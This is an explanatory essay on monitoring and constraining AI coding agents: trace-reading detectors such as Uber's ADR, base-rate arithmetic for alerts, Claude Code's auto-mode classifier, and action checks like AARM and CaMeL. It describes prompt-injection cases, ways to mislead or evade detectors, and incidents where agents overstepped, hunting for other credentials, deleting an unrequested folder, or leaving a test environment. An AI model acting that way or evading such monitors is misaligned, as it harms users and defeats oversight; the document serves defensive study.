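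A model's written reasoning can also help show its intent, though it may not be a complete record of it. Anthropic's transcripts showed that one model had recognised its target as real and carried on, which the commands alone would not have revealed.

But the model generates its reasoning the same way as any other output, and it may leave out something that influenced the next action. For example, a model might write that it is deploying the site "to complete the task" without mentioning the help page. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, or none at all. Investigators should compare the reasoning with records that the model didn't write. If the model wrote that the user asked for a deployment, they can check the user's request. If it didn't mention the help page, they can still see from the trace that the agent had read it, though they can't be sure that the page caused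 the deployment.

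## How well do detectors that read an agent's context work?

A trace that contains the user's request and everything the agent read can help show whether an action was appropriate. No team of analysts can read ten thousand traces a day, so several groups give them to a second language model. The best-documented example is ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), which the transport company Uber runs on its employees' computers. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system raised no false alarms on the company's own benchmark, but that when analysts checked its alerts from daily use, about half were false.

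### From session files to an alert

ADR works in four steps:

1. Once an hour, a sensor on the employee's computer reads the session files that coding agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save locally. It rebuilds each session from the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. It also records which MCP servers and software packages the agent had available.
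2. GPT-4o screens every session for suspicious signs, such as a request for credentials, a change of permissions or a risky combination of ordinary steps. Its instructions tell it to pass a session on when in doubt.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the sessions that GPT-4o passes on. It can look up the source code of the tools the agent used, a list of known attack techniques, and the company's policies, and it chooses which of these to consult.
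4. Sessions that still look harmful go to analysts.

In the price-page example, the sensor would have collected the user's request for a layout fix, the help page and the call to deploy the site. GPT-4o would probably have detected that the user never asked for a deployment, and Claude could then have found a policy that releases need approval. Neither model could have checked whether the sales director had approved this release, because that information isn't in the session or any of the three sources.

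Each scan takes the sensor only 0.18 seconds, but an hourly scan finds most harm after it has happened. At Uber, credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. Li and colleagues rejected a gateway because it would have required changes to the agent programs and would have missed information stored on the computer.

Before deployment, Uber also used an offline tool called the Explorer to search for attacks that the detector might miss. One agent invents variants of known attacks, a second runs them in an isolated environment, and a third turns the most useful discoveries into advice for Claude to consult. The Explorer scores each attack as

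*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^1.2

where *ε* is how far the attack gets, *σ* is how natural it looks and *τ* is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives extra weight to damage. The highest-scoring attacks survive and produce new variants for the next round. To make the search end, Uber keeps the surviving share multiplied by the number of variants per survivor below 1. If 20% survive and each produces four variants, for example, every round has 80% as many attacks as the last. The search ends because it runs out of candidates, so it may stop before it finds the hardest attacks.

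### Results on the benchmarks

Uber's benchmark, ADR-Bench, has 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. The full set uses 133 MCP servers and averages 28.5 tool calls per task. Li and colleagues ran three other detectors on ADR-Bench. ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to Claude Sonnet 4. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check actions against 47 security policies. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a small classification model with fixed rules.

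| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 260) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 33% | 40% |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 23% | 21% |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 17% | 19% |

This is a large lead, although Uber built both the detector and the test. The malicious tasks come from the same list of 17 attack techniques that Claude uses during an investigation, which probably helped ADR. But even without that list, ADR caught 24 attacks, more than any of the other detectors.

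ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations. It caught only one of the five in which the attacker misused the agent's legitimate permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but detectors most need context to catch this type of harm.

On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR caught all 38 malicious tasks and flagged 3 of the 55 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5.5%. It had raised no false alarms on ADR-Bench, which Uber designed. Its lead over the other detectors was also smaller on AgentDojo. ALRPHFS caught 32 malicious tasks with the same number of false alarms as ADR, and LlamaFirewall caught 37 but flagged 21 harmless tasks.

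### Which context helped?

Li and colleagues then removed one part of ADR at a time and reran ADR-Bench. Some of the recall figures they report aren't possible with 42 attacks. Without screening, for instance, reported recall was 0.805, which matches 33 of 41 attacks, but 33 of 42 is 0.786 and 34 of 42 is 0.810.

The number of false positives can also be estimated from the F1 score, which is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by that doubled number plus the false positives and the misses. Without source code, ADR caught 24 attacks and missed 18, with an F1 of 0.676. This implies about five false positives, since 48 / (48 + 18 + 5) is 0.676.

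| Version of ADR | Reported recall | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.667 | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without screening by GPT-4o | 0.805 | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without source code | 0.571 | 24 of 42 | about 5 |
| Without the list of attack techniques | 0.585 | 24 of 41 | about 2 |
| Without company policies | 0.675 | 27 of 40 | 0 |

The missing attacks may be tasks that failed to run or produced no usable verdict. They are few, but they make recall appear to rise slightly without company policies, even though ADR caught one fewer attack. Li and colleagues single out source code as the most important source, but removing the list of techniques reduced the number of attacks caught by just as much. The two differ more clearly in false alarms, which suggests that reading a tool's code helped Claude recognise harmless uses of it. Some of these differences could be chance,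 because they are small and the models' answers vary between runs.

Company policies made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in ADR-Bench break obvious security rules, so Claude didn't need a policy to recognise them. If so, the benchmark contains few cases like the price page, where the action is harmful only because the company's policy forbids it.

The screening step is meant to have high recall, but it apparently caused ADR to miss about five more attacks. Screening also reduced the average cost per task from $0.031 to $0.024 and the average time from 28 seconds to 18.5.

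### In production, half the alerts were false

By the time of the paper, ADR had run at Uber for more than ten months. It covered over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts sorted its alerts into three groups:

- 34% were true positives, most often credentials that an employee or agent had exposed.
- 17% were true but not malicious. These came mainly from Uber's own security staff, who attack the company's systems to test them.
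- 49% were false positives, largely from sessions with a lot of material, such as an analysis of a large codebase.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the difference from the benchmark. First, ADR-Bench covers a wide range of attacks without trying to match how often each occurs, whereas in production leaked secrets are fairly common and other attacks are extremely rare. Second, they argue that many of the false positives were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts later found harmless, and that these referrals differ from plain errors on a benchmark task.

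The first reason is sound. The second is less convincing, because an analyst has to open the session whatever the alert is called. If complicated harmless sessions cause most of the false alarms, a benchmark with 260 harmless tasks and no false alarms probably includes too few complicated ones.

Although 49% of ADR's alerts were false, it may have flagged a much smaller share of harmless sessions. If 10,000 sessions produced 100 alerts, for example, the 49 false ones would make the false-positive rate about 0.5%. Nobody outside Uber can calculate the real rate, because Li and colleagues don't give the number of alerts. Recall in production is also unknown, because the analysts labelled only sessions that had raised an alert.

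The true positives are also weak evidence of how well ADR finds attacks that depend on context, since simple pattern matching can find many exposed credentials. In slides for the same conference, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as "surprisingly rare in production". They can count only the injections somebody found, but ADR's results on AgentDojo suggest it would have caught many familiar kinds of attack.

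Some of the incidents in the slides involved no attacker. One agent couldn't log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again, but instead it searched for other credentials, found the keys to some remote machines and began exploring those machines. Uber's EDR software raised alerts, so a conventional tool can detect an agent's bad judgment if it leads to actions that are suspicious in themselves.

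### Why rare harm produces mostly false alerts

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts if what it looks for is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains this with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Among a million people, the test would correctly identify 99 of the 100 who are sick but also give a positive result to 9,999 who are healthy.

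The same calculation applies to alerts. If *b* is the base rate (the share of sessions that are harmful), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affected ten records each, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a false-positive rate had to be.

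For agents, suppose a company has 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector with ADR's benchmark recall of 0.667.

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 7 | 100 | 6% |
| 0.1% | about 7 | 10 | 40% |
| 0.01% | about 7 | 1 | 87% |

Better recall would hardly raise precision. Even a detector that caught all 10 harmful sessions would have a precision of only 9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

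ADR flagged none of the 260 harmless benchmark tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.15%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 260 tasks would be (1 − *f*)²⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 1.15%. At that rate, 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 115 false alerts.

For half the alerts to be correct in this example, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless session in 1,500. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, Uber would need to test the detector on about 4,500 harmless tasks, 17 times as many as ADR-Bench has, and get no false alarms.

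Uber's analysts found 34 true positives for every 49 false ones, a much better ratio than in the first row of the table. If one session in a thousand were harmful and recall were the same, that ratio would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The actual rate may be higher, because exposed credentials are probably more common than one in a thousand sessions.

### Other tests from 2026

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are old models, so newer ones might do better. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 149 runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of workplace tasks. In some tasks, users make malicious requests, and in others, the agent does harm through carelessness. For each action, Claude received the task, the agent's recent steps and the action the agent was about to take. A run counted as detected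 if Claude called one action malicious or three actions suspicious.

Claude detected 66 of the 81 harmful runs (81.5%) and flagged 8 of the 68 harmless ones (11.8%). To reduce the cost, Zhang and colleagues added rules to select which actions Claude should check. This version used 69% fewer tokens, detected 59 harmful runs (72.8%) and flagged 4 harmless ones (5.9%).

The fall in false alarms could be due to chance. On a separate set of 33 harmless runs, the version with rules flagged 8, or 24%. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that two earlier labelling methods agreed on, and left out those in which the agent attempted harm but didn't complete it. Ambiguous runs would probably have been harder to judge.

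Zhang and colleagues had also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to tune the rules and the instructions for checking, keeping only changes that increased the score

*J* = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (cost / original cost)

This score gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positive rate. If 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, ten more points of recall would catch one more harmful session, while ten more points of false positive rate would add 999 false alerts. A company that tunes a detector for everyday use should give false positives much more weight.

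*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five models on 5,219 saved traces from four collections. Four write an explanation with each verdict, while the fifth, JEV, answers fixed questions with only a score and a probability. JEV and GLM-5.2 had the highest average F1 scores, 77.8 and 74.1 out of 100.

JEV and GLM-5.2 both did much worse on MCPHunt, the largest collection, which tests whether agents carry data such as credentials from one MCP server to another. JEV found 69% of the harmful traces, but only 55% of its alerts were correct. GLM-5.2 found only 31% of the harmful traces, though 80% of its alerts were correct. Wang and Gao had revised the labels for this collection and one other, and they recommend that future studies use independently reviewed labels.

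The table applies the rates from these tests to 10,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful. The false-positive rates for MCPHunt are estimates from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR on AgentDojo | 100% | 5.5% | 10 | 545 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 checking every action, OpenAgentSafety | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8 | 1,175 |
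| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with rules, OpenAgentSafety | 72.8% | 5.9% | 7 | 588 |
| GLM-5.2 on MCPHunt | 31% | about 2% | 3 | about 200 |
| JEV on MCPHunt | 69% | about 17% | 7 | about 1,700 |

Many everyday sessions are surely easier to judge than benchmark tasks, so these figures are probably too pessimistic. But a detector would need to do far better on everyday sessions than on benchmark tasks before an analyst could trust most of its alerts.

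### A detector in everyday use

Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar detector, a classifier that decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect, when the user would otherwise have to approve it. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's announcement, the first of the classifier's two stages wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted.

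The 0.4% false-positive rate applies to single tool calls, and a session may contain dozens. If the classifier checked all 28.5 calls of an average ADR-Bench task and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly block at least one call in about 11% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.996²⁸·⁵). Companies comparing detectors should therefore check whether each rate is per call or per session.

An outside test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which something the agent may change is close to something it may not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). Claude Opus provided the reference labels and people verified them, so the test depends partly on a model's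 judgment.

The 17% and 81% figures come from different kinds of cases, so they don't contradict each other. The 81% shows that the classifier is weak when permitted and forbidden actions look alike, but it isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use. Ambiguous targets also occur in real work. In one of Uber's examples, a user asked an agent to delete folder "A" and the agent also deleted folder "A B".

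### What can go wrong with a model as judge

Claude's verdicts on the same actions can vary. Zhang and colleagues found ten harmful runs that Claude detected when it checked every action but missed when rules selected which actions it checked. In five, the rules had skipped the action that mattered. In the other five, Claude had seen the relevant actions but judged them more mildly or found too few of them suspicious. The totals suggest that the version with rules also caught three runs that the full check missed.

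Replacing the model can have a larger effect. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) tested one detector with five different models on 44 malicious agent skills. Recall ranged from 55% with Gemini 3 Pro to 86% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, though more powerful than Sonnet 4.5, reached only 64%. Forty-four cases are too few to rank the models, according to the paper, but a company shouldn't assume an upgrade will improve its detector. Uber keeps its models and instructions at fixed versions and repeats both benchmarks before changing a model or instruction.

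Detectors sometimes return no verdict. In Wang and Gao's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a usable answer for only 59% of traces, and its 98.7% accuracy on one collection covers only 151 of the 500 traces. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked Claude from checking a trace, mostly when it contained an attack, and they counted each block as a detection. This is a sensible precaution, but part of the detection rate may therefore come from the safeguards rather than Claude's verdicts. If a company instead treated traces without a verdict as harmless, an attacker could evade the detector with any text that triggered a block.

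**The detector reads text that an attacker may have written.** ADR gives its models the full session, which may include a malicious web page or email. Either could contain text meant to mislead the detector as well as the agent, such as a false claim that the session is an authorised security test. The claim would be plausible at Uber, where 17% of alerts came mainly from such tests. A detector would need to check the claim against a reliable list of tests rather than trust the session.

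Anthropic instead withholds tool outputs from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, so that malicious text in a file or web page can't influence it, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. In the price-page example, this classifier could still notice that the user had asked only for a layout fix. It would have more trouble with an agent that finds a second, related fault in a bug report and sensibly fixes both, because the classifier couldn't see the report that explains the extra work.

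**Reading context takes money and time.** At $0.024 per session, ADR would cost $240 a day for 10,000 sessions, assuming real sessions cost as much as benchmark tasks. Hu and colleagues report that Uber had more than 200,000 sessions a day in 2026, which would cost $4,800 a day or about $1.75 million a year. Wang and Gao estimate that JEV costs about $0.0002 per trace and GLM-5.2 about $0.015. JEV typically took one second and GLM-5.2 took 33. A 33-second delay doesn't matter for a check the next morning, but few users would accept it before every tool call.

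Wang and Gao suggest using JEV to screen traces and sending the suspicious ones to a slower model for review. This would reduce cost and false alarms, but the combined system would miss anything that either model misses. On MCPHunt, if the two models' mistakes were independent, the false-positive rate would fall to about 0.3% and recall to about 22%. Their mistakes are probably correlated, so recall should fall less than that. ADR and auto mode show the same tradeoff. ADR caught fewer attacks with screening than without it, and the second stage of auto mode's classifier reduced false alarms but raised its miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

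### The people who check the alerts

Most of these systems still depend on a person for the final decision, and people make these decisions poorly when they have to make them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission requests, but 39% of the plans it presents. The 3% rate alone doesn't show poor judgment, since most requests could be harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a study that Hyrax describes, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

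Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it had just made auto mode the default for most of its plans. But Uber has noticed the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe employees who approve more than 50 actions in a session, and others who turn off approval altogether.

Examining alerts is security analysts' main job, so they are probably more careful than a programmer trying to finish a task. But they also lose trust in a system that is often wrong. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships, and concludes that most would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He notes that nobody had tested this in computer security. At Uber, almost exactly half of ADR's alerts are false, and analysts have kept using it.

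Security analysts may be used to worse alert queues. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a conventional security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were successful attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. A queue in which a third of the alerts reveal a real problem is good by comparison, although the two sets of labels aren't equivalent.

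The number of alerts matters as much as the share that are correct. In the earlier example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, analysts would receive about 107 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take almost 18 hours, or more than two eight-hour workdays. At 200,000 sessions a day and the same rates, the company would need about 45 analysts.

Security teams often reduce the number of alerts they must review by adding exclusions, which stop a rule from raising an alert on activity they know to be legitimate. Uber could exclude its own security testers and remove most of the 17% of alerts that were true but harmless. But the exclusion would also cover an attacker who took over a tester's account, or an agent that went beyond its task while working for a tester. Limiting the exclusion to the systems and dates of an approved test would be safer, but someone would have to record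 each test before it began.

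## Can limits on an agent's actions reduce the need for detection?

A detector has to identify harm however the agent came to cause it. If the agent can't take a forbidden action at all, the security team doesn't have to predict every web page, prompt or chain of reasoning that might lead to it.

In the earlier price-page example, a monitor couldn't tell whether the user or a help page had prompted the deployment. But if the deployment service requires a recorded approval from the sales director before publishing new prices, any deployment without that approval fails, whatever prompted the agent to attempt it. Once the director has approved the prices, the deployment can go ahead.

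### One tool call through a policy check

The service can enforce this rule only if the agent has no other way to publish the site. In the original example, the agent ran a program that could read the keys to the company's cloud account, so it could have uploaded the files directly. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a design that closes such side routes. Applied to the price page, it would work like this:

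1. The agent proposes a deployment. It can't perform one, because only a separate program, the executor, can reach the cloud service.
2. A gateway outside the agent adds facts that the agent might otherwise falsify, such as the logged-in user and the session. It then writes out the whole request in a fixed form, including the destination and the exact version of the files.
3. A policy engine checks the request against the company's rules and ties its approval to a fingerprint of that request.
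4. The executor computes the fingerprint again. It deploys the site only if the two fingerprints match, the approval is recent and nobody has used it before.

If the agent swapped in different files after the approval, the fingerprint would change and the executor would refuse.

The policy engine can do more than approve or refuse. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, defines five possible decisions:

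| Decision | What happens to the tool call | Price-page example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs unchanged | The sales director has approved this version |
| Deny | It doesn't run | The sales director has rejected this version |
| Modify | It runs with different arguments | The policy engine changes the destination to an internal test site |
| Step up | It waits for a person | The policy engine asks the sales director |
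| Defer | It waits for missing information | The approval system is down, so the policy engine can't look up the approval |

### What AARM specifies

AARM is an open specification, published in February 2026, for systems that check an agent's actions just before they take effect. Errico argues that neither the model nor the program around it can serve as a security boundary, because both process untrusted text. A harmful action still has to go through a tool, so AARM puts the check there.

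The checker also keeps a record of the session. After action *n*, the record is

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}

where *a*ₙ is the action, *o*ₙ is its result, and *δ*ₙ is whatever the checker has worked out from them, such as how sensitive the data is. The checker judges each new action together with this record. One of Errico's example rules blocks email to an outside address if the agent has already read personal data in the session. An agent could then read the customer table or email a partner, but not do the first and then the second.

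The record may also include a "semantic distance", which is meant to show when an agent has drifted from its task. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the user's request and the action. In Errico's example, the user wants a sales summary for the company's leaders, but the agent tries to email customer data to a partner, and the distance is 0.72. The measure would probably work less well on the price page, where an unrequested deployment might look close to the request because fixing the page and publishing it concern the same topic. AARM recommends the measure but doesn't require it, and lets each company choose its threshold.

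Compliant systems must also sign a record of every decision and tie each action to a user, a service account and an agent. By default, they deny a deferred action if no answer arrives in time. If nothing indicates how sensitive some data is, the system must treat it as highly sensitive. This caution might cause the checker to block a lot of ordinary email at a company that has labelled few of its files.

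Errico specifies what such a system must do but reports no tests of one. Errico estimates that fixed rules can run in under a millisecond and that calculating semantic distance may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but leaves the measurements to later studies. The compliance checks cover only the mechanism, so a system could pass every check while enforcing badly chosen rules. In one check, for example, a tester writes a rule that denies an action, attempts the action and confirms that it doesn't run. The specification is also inconsistent about what should happen when the checker breaks down. The core requirements forbid letting actions through unchecked, but the description of a checker built into the agent's own software lists this as an option.

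Ma and Schmid tested their design, SecureClaw, on the AgentDojo benchmark. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70% to 61%. SecureClaw also keeps sensitive data away from the agent, so the drop in successful attacks may not come from the action check alone.

### Permissions, isolation and fixed workflows

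Narrow permissions give an agent only the access that its task needs. Suppose a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but not touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. An injected instruction to change the project's settings would fail, but one to post something harmful in the comment box would still work, because the agent needs the box for its task.

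Isolation means running the agent in a closed environment, such as a virtual machine with few outside connections. This limits the damage even from code that nobody has reviewed, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the connections that remain. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that if an isolated agent may send email, an injected instruction can still make it leak data that way. OpenAI's agents likewise got out of their test environment through a package service they were allowed to use.

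In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides the steps and the model only fills in parts of them. For example, a support system might always read a ticket, have a model classify it, look up the sender's invoices, and have the model draft a reply. A malicious ticket could cause a wrong classification or a misleading reply, but it couldn't make the system look up somebody else's invoices. The tool calls would also come in the same order every time, so a baseline could be about as narrow as the one for sendmail. However, the system can't help a customer whose problem needs a step the programmer didn't foresee. That may be acceptable for refunds, but a fixed workflow would rule out most of what people use coding agents for.

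### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model write a new plan for each task but fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The plan might be:

```
text = read_file("bill.txt")
bill = extract(text, "account number and amount")
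send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the parts involved:

1. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, a conventional program, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the values. This model has no tools.
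4. The interpreter attaches a "capability" to each value, which records where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

If an attacker adds a line to the bill telling the agent to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, the email isn't sent, because the quarantined model that reads the line can't send email and the plan has no step that does. The attacker can still change the account number, because the plan takes it from the file. Only the policy check can stop that payment, for example by refusing any account number that came from an untrusted source.

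*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how many attacks the fixed plan should stop without any policy. AgentDojo's banking tests pair each of 16 tasks with each of nine attacks, for 144 pairs. In 97 of them (67%), the attack needs a step that the plan for that task would never contain.

### CaMeL's security and its cost

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in the original tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, three times per task, both with and without its security policies.

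| Model | Policies | Tasks completed (no attack) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the policies off, about 99% or more of the attacks failed. Garby and colleagues didn't test the models without CaMeL, so the models themselves may be part of the reason. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. Some of the attack runs didn't finish, and the table covers only those that did.

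*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better planning won't help with tasks that the policies forbid. With the policies on, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 completed the same number of tasks, which suggests that the policies limited both models.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. The attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that removes suspected injections from text, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages would fit a set of 40 cases, in which case CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor and completed 25 fewer tasks.

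Most companies would choose the filter on those numbers, but filters may do worse against an attacker who keeps trying. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite attacks, using only information about which ones had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Of the five defences that had stopped all or nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, held up against the rewritten versions.

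CaMeL also can't plan a task in advance if the steps are in the untrusted text, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. One such task is "Follow the setup instructions in this project." In one test by Garby and colleagues, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a plan that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. This was a way to complete the task, but it gave control of the tools to whoever had written the file, and an attack succeeded.

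### Uber's check for secrets

Uber's detection system often raised alerts too late and found more exposed credentials than analysts could review by hand, so Li and colleagues added a check that scans each prompt before it reaches Cursor or Claude Code and can block it. Without using a language model, the check looks for text that matches the known formats of passwords and keys, and for high-entropy strings, whose characters look random.

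Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the check flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. About half of the main system's alerts were false. Li and colleagues don't report how many credentials the check missed, so its recall is unknown. A password such as "Summer2026" has no standard format and doesn't look very random, so the check might well miss it.

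Fixed patterns work well for blocking secrets because a working key rarely belongs in a prompt, so the text alone is enough to justify blocking it. But a deployment command looks the same whether or not the director has approved the prices, so a pattern that blocks an unapproved deployment would also block an approved one. Li and colleagues found that simple checks fail when the decision depends on what a tool does, what led to the call or what company policy allows.

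### Writing a policy for a vague request

For most actions, somebody has to write a policy. CaMeL has a policy for each tool, written in Python. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent rules. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that writing policies takes expert knowledge and that there is no automatic method.

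A system could instead derive a policy from each request. This is fairly easy for the comment on issue 745, because the request names both the issue and the action. Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. By then the agent has read text from strangers, and if the system uses that text to decide the new permissions, an attacker may influence them. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this problem as unsolved. They note that clearing the agent's context and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

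The request to pay a bill is harder still, because the user leaves the agent to find the account number and the amount. The agent can get them only from the bill, which an attacker may have changed.

| Policy | Genuine bill | Bill with the attacker's account number |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: refuse account numbers from files | Not paid | Not paid |
| Loose: accept them if the user asked to pay the bill | Paid | The attacker receives the money |

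Garby and colleagues tried a compromise in their own agent, Randori. The model can "endorse" a particular piece of untrusted data in its plan, before anyone has read the data. Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved a task like this one, in which the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Without endorsement the attack failed, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues conclude that tracking where data came from can't solve this case, because the genuine and false account numbers both come from the same file.

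A company could solve much of this problem with information from another source, such as a list of its suppliers' account numbers. Payments to known suppliers would go through, while a payment to the attacker would be blocked because the account number would not be on the list. Somebody would still have to check each new supplier. Asking the user to confirm the payment would help only if the user compared the number with a reliable record, and people who approve many requests tend to stop checking them. Errico lists this approval fatigue among AARM's open problems.

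Attacks also work best on vague requests. Ma and colleagues divided tasks into those that state the action and all its details, those that state the action but leave details to be found, and those that tell the agent to do whatever some text asks. Attacks succeeded much more often on the third kind. People use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out, so requiring users to write complete requests would remove much of the benefit.

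### What still has to be detected

The limits help with different parts of the monitoring problem:

| Limit | Behaviour that varies between runs | Actions that depend on context | Systems that change during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Leave fewer possible actions for a baseline to cover | Don't help with permitted actions | Restrict what new tools and helper agents can reach, if they get no wider credentials |
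| Isolation | Doesn't reduce the variation, but limits the damage | Doesn't help | Gives the system a clear edge, if the team knows every way out |
| Fixed workflow | Removes most variation in the order of tool calls | Gives each call a known purpose | Makes the connections known in advance |
| CaMeL | Allows a new plan each time, but outsiders can't add steps | Records where data came from, but not whether it is genuine | Lists the tools in the plan before the run starts |

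None of these limits prevents an agent from misusing the actions it is allowed to take. Ma and Schmid state that SecureClaw doesn't guarantee that an approved action is what the user wanted. An agent that may issue refunds of up to $100 can still refund the wrong customer. Detecting this error requires context such as the customer's ticket and order history.

Policies also contain mistakes. A rule that is too strict will probably draw complaints from employees whose work it blocks, but everything appears to work when a rule is too loose. For example, a list of approved recipients might include a contractor who left last year, and nobody would notice until an agent sent that person a confidential file. Security teams therefore need to review what their policies allow as well as what they block.

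Finally, the enforcement point can fail. Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. If a plan inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. Another flaw could reveal secrets. For example, a plan could be written to change a variable only if an account balance was above a certain amount. CaMeL marked the variable as secret if the change happened but not if the plan skipped it, so the plan could send out the unchanged value and reveal whether the balance was above that amount.

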